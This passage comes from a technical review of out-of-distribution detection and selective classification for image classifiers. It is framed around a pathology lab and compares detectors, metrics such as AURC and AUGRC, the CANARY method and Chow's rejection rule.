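On OpenImage-O, ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH was slightly worse than MSP, ViM equalled it, and no detector beat it by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the methods disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures, while ASH tended to flag ones that resemble text. These tendencies help on a test set whose style differs from ImageNet's, regardless of its classes.

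The middle column is the most worrying for a laboratory with a new scanner. All nine figures are below 50%, so a cartoon of a known object usually scored as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. With ViM this happened in about 64% of pairs. MSP's figure was the closest to 50%.

These figures could still overstate the number of unnecessary alarms, because networks misclassify many of the cartoons and a laboratory would want alarms for those. The appendix avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified images. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured how many correctly classified images it also flagged. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

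| Score | Correct ImageNet images flagged | Correct ImageNet-C images flagged | Correct ImageNet-R images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

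This is close to the laboratory's audit, but the threshold is set using the new classes instead of the familiar images. Maximum logit and MSP look the same on ordinary photographs. On corrupted ones, maximum logit rejects 12 percentage points more correct answers than MSP, and ViM rejects 32 points more.

### Is style really the cause?

Cartoons might be further from ImageNet than the new classes are, in which case a detector should give them higher anomaly scores. To check, Yang and colleagues measured how far each image was from its closest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each collection. For energy, the line started at an AUROC of 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD. ViM and ReAct also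 had significantly higher starting points for ImageNet-R, but MSP did not.

One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. A network classified it correctly with about 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it as more familiar than over 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich, with 98% confidence. MSP still scored it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but the figure fell to 83.7% for energy and about 61% for ViM and ReAct. A single picture is weak evidence, but any laboratory can repeat this test on hundreds of its own images.

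The researchers also ran detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so a sensible detector should do no better or worse than guessing. The detectors scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently rated blurred images as unfamiliar, and noisy images and ImageNet-R as familiar. Simple image statistics, such as sharpness, can therefore change these scores even when a network has learned nothing. The check does not show how much of a trained network's alarm rate comes from such statistics, because training changes the features completely.

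### How a better AUROC can mean missing more errors

Maximum logit is better than MSP at finding new classes (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at finding errors (84.1% against 86.9%), even though every new-class image is also an error.

The explanation lies in the familiar images that the network misreads. For new-class detection they count as normal, so the AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct familiar images against new classes) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misread familiar images against new classes),

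where a is the network's accuracy on familiar images. Yang and colleagues measured each part.

| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct familiar images against new classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misread familiar images against new classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correct against misread familiar images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

At 76% accuracy, typical of a ResNet-50, the formula gives about 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for maximum logit. Maximum logit loses about half a point on the correctly classified images and gains 1.7 points on the misclassified ones. Its whole advantage therefore comes from rating the network's mistakes as more familiar, and it ranks the new classes almost exactly where MSP does.

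For example, MSP flags the slide with logits 10, 10 and 1, but maximum logit does not. Not flagging it counts as correct in a test for new classes, but as a miss in a test for errors if the classifier chose the wrong diagnosis.

### Counting shifted images as normal

Most benchmarks for detecting new classes leave out covariate shift, so they don't penalise a detector for reacting to it. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed adding shifted images of known classes to the test and counting them as normal. In one of their benchmarks, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as normal, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as new. They also proposed a score, SEM, designed to cancel out the effect of image style.

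*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the full-spectrum setting to a large set of detectors on ImageNet. It added 10,000 images from ImageNet-C to the ordinary test photographs, along with all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. The AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points for new classes that are hard to tell from the known ones.

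| Method | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| SHE (compares features with stored class patterns) | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| MOS (trains the network on groups of related classes) | 72.9% | 66.2% |

MOS fell the least. Training the network with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result at the time.

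The averages in the last column understate the drop on shifted images. The test contains 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones. MSP scored 76.0% against the ordinary images and 60.8% overall, so it scored only about 47% against the shifted ones, slightly worse than guessing.

The full-spectrum test has a serious flaw for the laboratory's purpose because it counts shifted images as normal even when the network misclassifies them. The network's accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary images and 54.4% on the combined set, which implies that it was right on only about 35% of the shifted images. The laboratory wants a detector to flag the other 65%, but the test penalizes a detector for doing so. The audit therefore separates shifted slides that the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

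Other papers use the opposite convention. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a test in which ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch are the images to detect. A detector that scores high on that test would score low in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, so a buyer comparing detectors needs to check which images each paper counted as normal.

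### Raising the shift one step at a time

In collections such as ImageNet-R, an image is either a photograph or a cartoon, with no steps in between. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades shifts in steps. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and a learned transformation that splits CLIP's features into a content half and a style half. The split worked fairly well. Classification using only the content half gave the right ImageNet class 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the full features and 7% for the style half.

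For each half, they measured how far each ImageNet-21K image was from its near neighbours in ImageNet, and sorted the images into eight levels of content shift and eight of style shift. Because those photographs vary little in style, they also generated images in 51 styles, from realistic photographs to paper cut-outs. They treated each group in turn as the images to detect, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, with each step.

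| Score | Content, real images | Style, real images | Content, generated images | Style, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On real images, content affected detection far more than style did, which seems to contradict ImageNet-OOD. A moderate change of style made the images slightly harder to detect, and Long and colleagues suggest that this is because it interferes with the features that carry content. The generated images include much larger changes of style, and for most of the scores in the table, a stronger style made them easier to detect. The Mahalanobis distance responded about as much to a step of style as to a step of content, while MSP hardly responded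 to style.

The accuracy of these steps depends on how well CLIP measures content and style, and a content step is not the same size as a style step. The benchmark doesn't record whether the classifier labeled each image correctly, so it can show what changes a score but not how many of the resulting alarms are false.

### Small shifts raise hardly any alarms

The clearest evidence on mild changes comes from Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They wanted to detect covariate shift itself, so they counted every shifted image as one a detector should flag. They ran 14 standard detectors on the features of a vision transformer and measured how far each image collection lay from ImageNet in the network's last layer. One collection, GenImage, contains computer-generated pictures of ImageNet's classes.

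| Shifted images | Distance from ImageNet | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.015 | 57.5% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| GenImage | 0.074 | 59.2% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.215 to 0.383 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.344 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 87.1% |

These scores did little better than guessing on the two nearby collections. Twelve methods designed for anomaly detection did no better on ImageNet-V2, with AUROCs between 50% and 55%.

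This is consistent with the earlier results once we account for the size of the shift. *ImageNet-OOD* used corruptions, sketches and artistic renditions, which are all large changes, and most of the shifted images in OpenOOD's test are of the same kind. Detectors raise very many alarms after changes like these and almost none after small ones. Size is not the only factor, though. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R lie at similar distances, yet ViM detects renditions much better than corruptions, and MSP does the reverse.

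A detector should raise few alarms when the classifier still works, for example when a scanner alters colours only slightly. But a small shift can also come with many errors, and then having few alarms is dangerous. In Averly and Chao's test, for example, MSP raised hardly any extra alarms on ImageNet-V2, although the ResNet-50 made many errors there. An audit should therefore include both a mild and a drastic change, and check the classifier's errors on each.

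The small shifts do leave traces in the images. DisCoPatch, a detector trained on examples of shifted images, reached 90.6% on ImageNet-V2 but only 72.0% on ImageNet-R. Gabetni and colleagues found that the transformer's middle layers separated shifted images from ordinary ones better than its last layers, which specialise in telling classes apart. The middle layers are therefore worth monitoring if a laboratory wants to know about every change of scanner, but there is little reason to monitor them if it only wants to know about errors.

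### Do the results hold for newer networks?

The *ImageNet-OOD* experiments used only convolutional networks, so their ranking of detectors is partly out of date. Detectors are still sensitive to strong corruption, however. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports results for two small transformers, on clean images and under the most severe level of 15 corruptions. MSP's AUROC for detecting new classes fell from 79.8% on clean images to 57.0% on corrupted ones for one transformer, and from 84.3% to 63.4% for the other. Energy had a higher AUROC than MSP on clean images for both transformers, but it lost more than 20 points on each.

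Newer results also support MSP's strength at finding errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared scores on convolutional networks and transformers trained on four smaller image collections. On both types of network, simple scores based on the output probabilities were the best at finding misclassified images. The best scores for detecting new classes depended on the type of network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the new images were close to the known ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became more distant. On transformers, most of the leading scores relied on a residual, as ViM does.

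Larger pretrained networks may help. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, detected new classes better than an ordinary ImageNet network in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. CLIP was clearly better only for new classes very different from the known ones.

Even two networks of the same design can need different detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no detector was best for every version, and that some training recipes that made the classifier more accurate also made detection slightly worse. A laboratory that retrains its classifier should therefore repeat the audit, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

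## Scoring each prediction for likely error

A laboratory that wants pathologists to reread doubtful slides needs a score that ranks the classifier's wrong answers below its right ones. In the ImageNet-OOD tests, maximum softmax probability (MSP) did this better than eight other, more elaborate scores. Researchers have tried for years to improve on MSP, mostly with small gains.

### From a score to a risk-coverage curve

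Selective classification goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. It works as follows.

1. The classifier f gives an answer f(x) for a slide x, and a confidence score g(x), such as MSP, rates how far to trust that answer.
2. The laboratory chooses a threshold τ. It accepts the answer if g(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise sends the slide to a pathologist.
3. Each threshold gives a coverage, the share of answers accepted, and a selective risk, the error rate among them. Lowering τ step by step from the highest score to the lowest traces out the risk-coverage curve.

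Suppose the classifier reads ten slides and gets three wrong. If we rank its predictions from most to least confident, the errors are at ranks 4, 8 and 10.

| Rank of last accepted slide | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 0% |
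| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

At half coverage, one of the five accepted answers is wrong, so the risk is 20%. At full coverage, the risk is 30% for any ranking, because the laboratory rejects nothing. A perfect ranking puts the three errors last, so its risk is zero up to 70% coverage. With a real score, rejecting more answers can raise the risk. Reducing coverage from 70% to 40% raises it from 14.3% to 25%, because the error at rank 4 is still accepted while three right answers are rejected.

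The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) turns the whole curve into one number. If Rₖ is the selective risk after accepting the k most confident of N answers, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

Lower is better. The example gives 0.153, and the perfect ranking gives 0.065.

### Repairing the area under the curve

AURC depends on the classifier's error rate as well as the confidence score. With a large test set, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the classifier's overall error rate. That is about 0.001 for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 0.050 for one with 30%. The second classifier can look worse even if its confidence score is much better at finding errors.

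Excess AURC is AURC minus the best value the classifier could reach. In the example, it is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains that the subtraction is meant to make scores comparable across models. It doesn't change the order of the scores when the laboratory compares them on one unchanged classifier and one set of slides, because the same number is subtracted from each.

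Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that excess AURC still depends on accuracy. They also object that both AURC and excess AURC give too much weight to a few very confident errors. An error at rank j adds 1/k to the selective risk at every k from j onwards, so errors at early ranks are counted more often and in larger fractions. Among 1,000 slides, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) similarly describes AURC as an average loss with a different weight for each input.

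This can reverse a comparison. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, three of them wrong.

| Score | Ranks of the errors | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 67% | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| B | 5, 6, 8 | 62% | 0.183 | 0.125 |

Score A puts more right answers above wrong ones, but AURC strongly prefers score B because of A's single error at the top.

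Traub and colleagues' own measure, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with "generalized risk", the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all slides, including rejected ones. The area under that curve is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the classifier's accuracy. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking now always improves the result. AUGRC is also easy to read, since it is the share of all slides that end up as accepted errors, averaged over all thresholds. For the errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10 it is 0.095, against 0.045 for a perfect ranking.

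The choice of measure matters on real data too. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a better result to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because its competitor had made a few very confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

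A laboratory may care a lot about confident errors, since nobody will reread those slides. However, AURC's weights come from dividing by small numbers and don't reflect how much harm an error does. If the laboratory knows that its pathologists can reread 20% of the slides, it should compare selective risk at 80% coverage and can ignore the rest of the curve.

### A broad test of confidence scores

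In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) brought together scores developed in separate research fields for much the same purpose. They found three pitfalls in earlier evaluations.

- Each field had its own measures and competitors. Some methods also change the classifier, and so change which answers are wrong. A method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC if the extra errors are easy to spot.
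- Most tests covered only familiar images or new classes. They left out covariate shifts, such as images from another hospital.
- Papers on novelty detection often gave catching errors as their purpose, but then tested whether a score could pick out images from elsewhere.

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses AURC to credit methods for preventing errors as well as finding them. It has six image collections: tissue patches, wild animals in automatic-camera photographs, ImageNet photographs in 13 broad categories (BREEDS), house-number digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The shifts include an unseen hospital, new camera locations, unseen subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes that are similar or unrelated to the known ones. For the new-class tests, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

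They compared MSP with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance. They also tested ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor, all of which train a network to estimate its own reliability. For another group of scores, they used Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and combining the results.

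The table shows AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the scores on vision transformers.

| Test | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout runs | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| BREEDS, familiar subtypes | 1.89 | 1.54 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, unseen subtypes | 105 | 108 | 120 | 159 |
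| Animals, new camera locations | 70.6 | 145 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 240 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, with photographs as new classes | 52.0 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Plain softmax confidence (MSP) was the best method overall. With or without dropout, it was at or near the top on familiar images and on every kind of covariate shift, and no method from the literature beat it across the whole range. The Mahalanobis distance and the maximum logit did best on many of the new-class tests, where every new image is an error. But even there the Mahalanobis distance was unreliable. On new animal species its AURC was 360, against 267 for MSP (lower is better).

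The tissue patches are the benchmark's closest match to the laboratory's slides, and MSP was not always the best method on them. With a convolutional network, ConfidNet beat MSP both at the familiar hospitals (5.04 against 10.1, where lower is better) and at the new one (132 against 143). DeepGamblers' own score did best of all at the familiar hospitals, at 4.08, but much worse than MSP at the new one, at 218. Results on this collection varied a lot between training runs, but a laboratory that chose DeepGamblers for its results on familiar slides could have done much worse than with MSP on slides from a new hospital.

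The dropout AURC of 304 for the new hospital is harder to interpret. Jaeger and colleagues trained the transformer for dropout separately, and AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks predictions by likely error. The figure therefore does not show whether the ranking or the classifier got worse. Measuring both together is useful in other comparisons. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than dropout-averaged MSP, but dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout-averaged MSP had the lower AURC on both (5.23 against 5.32, and 67.0 against 72.7).

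Rounding can also make MSP look worse than it is. With standard 32-bit numbers, slides whose top logits lead by 20 and by 30 both get a probability of exactly 1, so their order is lost. Jaeger and colleagues found that using 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. This one-line code change gave a larger gain than most new methods offer.

### Why softmax confidence is hard to beat

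If a classifier's softmax probabilities were correct, 1 minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would equal the probability that its answer is wrong, P(f(x) ≠ y | x), and no other score computed from the input could rank predictions better on average. Ranking requires only that the probabilities be in the right order, so a network that assigns 99% to answers that are right 90% of the time can still rank them well.

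A second score can therefore help only if it contains information about where the order is wrong. Many plausible scores contain very little. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that a trustworthy answer should survive small changes to the image. They altered each image slightly in six ways, including rotating, brightening and blurring it, then recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. On clean images, the resulting score was worse than MSP at finding errors in every family of networks. With convolutional networks whose features were frozen, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

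Their explanation is that a label can flip only if

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where m is the gap between the two highest logits and Δ is the change in the logits. The size of the gap is already in the softmax output, and a small gap usually means a low MSP. Only the size of Δ is new. Among images with similar gaps, it predicted errors with an AUROC of just 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

Consistency did help when the classifier's confidence was misleading. It did better than the logit gap on images with added noise, but this gain did not carry over to kinds of shift that Kalita and Singh had not used for fitting. It also separated adversarially attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%. The AUROC for MSP was 37%, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

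Adding a weak signal can make an error score worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used logistic regression to combine MSP, entropy and the distance from an image's features to the average of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, MSP and entropy together had an AUROC of 92.4% for finding errors, and adding the distance lowered it to 88.1%. This was one training run of one small network with a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence about better distances.

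### Why novelty distances do worse

Distances usually add nothing to MSP, even though they are computed from the network's features, which contain far more information than one probability. Shin and Kim (2026) examined why in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, averaging results over 77 shifted test sets (75 versions of ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R). With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC for detecting errors was 85% for MSP, 42% for the Mahalanobis distance and 49% for the nearest-neighbour distance. With ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, the figures were 85%, 81% and 53%.

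The argument for a second score starts from a real limitation of maximum softmax probability (MSP). At any point in feature space, MSP rises fastest along its gradient, and a small step at right angles to the gradient leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so MSP is locally insensitive to changes in 767 directions. The same is true of any score that consists of a single number, including a distance. The argument therefore shows that a second score could capture changes that MSP misses, but not that those changes are useful.

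Researchers varied three choices in the design of a distance: which part of the features to use, how to measure the distance, and whether to compare an image with all the training images or only with those of its predicted class. When the distance was used alone, the last choice mattered most, changing AUROC by 5.6 points. When the distance was combined with MSP, that choice changed AUROC by only about 0.2 points.

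This is probably because training separates the classes in feature space, so differences between classes dominate the distances. A slide whose features fall between adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma is far from both class averages, but it also has a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). Shin and Kim call this overlap between the two scores "conditional redundancy". The distance can also grow for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, such as a new scanner's colours, which makes correct predictions look unreliable.

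Shin and Kim propose using the residual, the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ViM also uses a residual, but measures only its length. Shin and Kim compare it with residuals from the predicted class, because a residual that is typical of one class may be unusual for another. They use distances to actual examples because the residuals were close to a normal distribution in some networks but had many more extreme values in others.

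### How CANARY combines the two

The resulting method, CANARY, needs no further training of the classifier. It has four steps.

1. **Remove the main directions.** Take the features φ(x) of the training images that the classifier gets right. Compute their mean μ and their K = 512 main directions of variation by principal component analysis (PCA), and put these directions in the columns of a matrix V. The residual of a new image is r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ). For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
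2. **Measure the distance within the predicted class.** If the classifier's answer is adenocarcinoma, compare the slide's residual only with those of correctly classified adenocarcinomas. The distance d(x) runs to the 100th nearest of them.
3. **Turn both scores into percentiles.** Use a separate validation set and keep only the images that the classifier gets right. Let s_r be the share of them with a larger distance than the new image, and s_m the share with no higher MSP. A low value of either means that few correctly classified images look as doubtful.
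4. **Combine the percentiles.** The final score is S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. Choose the weight w by AUROC on ordinary labelled validation images, with no examples of shift.

The last step adapts Fisher's method for combining statistical tests by using unequal weights. Suppose slide A has s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.02, so its confidence is normal but its residual is very unusual. Slide B has s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50. MSP ranks A above B. With w = 0.8, A scores −1.19 and B scores −0.87, so CANARY ranks A lower and a pathologist sees it first. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.91, and the order matches MSP's.

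### How much CANARY gains

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with MSP on the 77 shifted test sets for each of five networks, 385 comparisons in total. CANARY matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382 of them and its AUROC in 379. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.02 percentage points. The table shows averages, with excess AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | MSP's AUROC on ordinary images | Weight w | AUROC under shift, MSP | AUROC under shift, CANARY | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, CANARY |
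|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 83.89% | 84.01% | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.31% | 85.76% | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 82.98% | 83.77% | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 87.5 | 78.0 |

CANARY helps more when MSP performs worse on ordinary images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning fit this pattern. Under shift, CANARY added 0.08 points for the version with an MSP AUROC of 87.8% and 0.42 points for the version with 86.5%. A laboratory can therefore use its existing labelled slides to estimate whether CANARY is worth installing.

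The count of 382 makes the gains sound more impressive than they are. For each network, 75 of the 77 test sets are corrupted copies of the same photographs, so the comparisons are far from independent. AUGRC, which averages over all thresholds, gives a better sense of the size of the gains. By this measure, CANARY reduced the number of accepted errors per 1,000 images by about 2 for EfficientNet-B4, 1 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.2 for ViT-B/16.

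CANARY's gains were larger on natural shifts than on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where it added 0.4 points of AUROC for one network and 0.1 for another. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, EfficientNet-B4's AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. Results were mixed on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects. Excess AURC fell from 134.1 to 113.3 for Swin-B but stayed at 103.2 for ViT-B/16.

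Some distance scores beat CANARY on particular tests. fDBD, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes, had a lower excess AURC than CANARY on ImageNet-R with all five networks. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance beat both MSP and CANARY with one network, but with another its AUROC was 62%, against 79% for MSP. CANARY's main advantage is that it never did much worse than MSP, whereas fDBD's AUROC was up to 6.6 points below MSP's on some test sets.

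The experiments also leave some doubt about why CANARY works. For Swin-B, raising K from 0, which removes no directions, to 512 changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points. Shin and Kim take this as a sign that combining the scores cancels whatever repeats MSP. If so, removing the main directions beforehand is hardly necessary, and most of the benefit must come from comparing an image with its predicted class and giving that comparison a modest weight.

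Like MSP, CANARY cannot flag a slide whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim did not test it on medical images, and Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical image classifiers in which no single confidence score was best across all shifts. The laboratory should therefore test CANARY on its own slides before relying on it.

### What no confidence score can promise under shift

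A laboratory can use labelled slides to choose a threshold that limits selective risk with high probability, if future slides come from the same distribution. Gogulapati did this on CIFAR-10 with a 5% limit and 95% confidence. With 1,000 labelled images, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.1% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance, or on the combination that included it, met the requirement. Because the statistical bound covered 315 candidate rules at once, even a rule that accepted no errors had to accept at least 171 labelled images to qualify.

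These guarantees can fail as soon as the distribution changes. Jaeger and colleagues set a similar threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with a limit of 15%. ConfidNet stayed within the limit on familiar test images but began to exceed it on corrupted ones.

This can happen even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose the laboratory's threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With the old stain, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, so out of 1,000 answers the threshold accepts 855 right ones and 15 wrong ones, a selective risk of 1.7%. The new stain raises the classifier's error rate to 20%. If the threshold still accepts the same shares, it accepts 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the selective risk rises to 7.7%.

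The ranking itself may also get worse, and tests on familiar data may not reveal this. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared two networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The one that did better on data from its original source did worse on data from elsewhere. Heat maps of one network's confident answers highlighted the upper right lung both when it correctly found a collapsed lung and when there was none.

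Under concept shift, no confidence score can help, because the correct answers change while the slides, and so their scores, stay the same.

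## Combining an error score with a novelty score

Two of the laboratory's problem slides need different scores. The ambiguous slide has a low MSP, but its tissue looks familiar, so a novelty score may not flag it. A small-cell slide that the classifier confidently labels adenocarcinoma has a high MSP, so only a novelty score could flag it. CANARY also combines two scores, but Shin and Kim chose its weight to find errors on familiar images, not to catch new classes.

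Even perfect training on the three known labels would not fix MSP. Suppose a slide has a 90% chance of being small-cell carcinoma, a 9.8% chance of being adenocarcinoma, and a 0.1% chance for each of the other two labels. Softmax has no output for small-cell, so a perfect three-label classifier leaves out the 90% and rescales the rest, which gives adenocarcinoma 98%. A slide that certainly has one of the three known diagnoses, and has a 98% chance of being adenocarcinoma, gets the same MSP. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that any threshold on MSP will, in some cases, lead to a different decision from the best possible one.

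Novelty scores have the opposite weakness. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a ResNet-50 on 200 of ImageNet's classes and tested a score that sums the absolute values of an image's features. It separated random noise from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 97%, against 89% for MSP. For separating misclassified photographs from correctly classified ones, its AUROC was 48%, no better than guessing, against 90% for MSP.

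### From Chow's rule to a rule with two terms

Chow's rule deals with errors on familiar inputs. Suppose an accepted error costs 1 and a reread by a pathologist costs c. Accepting the classifier's answer for slide x costs, on average, the probability that the answer is wrong. A reread always costs c. The laboratory should therefore reject the answer when

1 − max_y P_in(y | x) > c,

where P_in is the distribution of familiar slides. With c = 0.1, it sends on every slide with more than a 10% chance of error. If the softmax probabilities are correct, this is just a threshold on MSP.

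Narasimhan and colleagues add a second kind of mistake. They assume that the inputs in deployment are a mixture of the familiar distribution P_in and an outside distribution P_out, and that accepting any outside input is a mistake. They then look for the classifier h and the rejection rule that minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(h(x) ≠ y and accepted) + c_in · P_in(rejected) + c_out · P_out(accepted).

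Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, c_out is the penalty for accepting an outside one, and the remaining weight applies to errors on familiar inputs that are accepted. These weights depend on how bad each mistake is, how common outside inputs are, and any limit on the number of rereads.

The best rule follows from comparing the two choices for each slide. Accepting slide x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · (1 − max_y P_in(y | x)) + c_out · P_out(x) to the total. Rejecting it adds c_in · P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the rule. Reject when

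(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max_y P_in(y | x)) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

The left side is a weighted sum of the chance of error and the density ratio, or how many times more likely the slide is under the outside distribution than under the familiar one. The rule always rejects a slide that could not come from the familiar distribution (P_in(x) = 0). Setting c_out = 0 removes the density ratio and leaves Chow's rule, with c = c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in + c_out = 1, the chance of error disappears and the rule becomes pure novelty detection.

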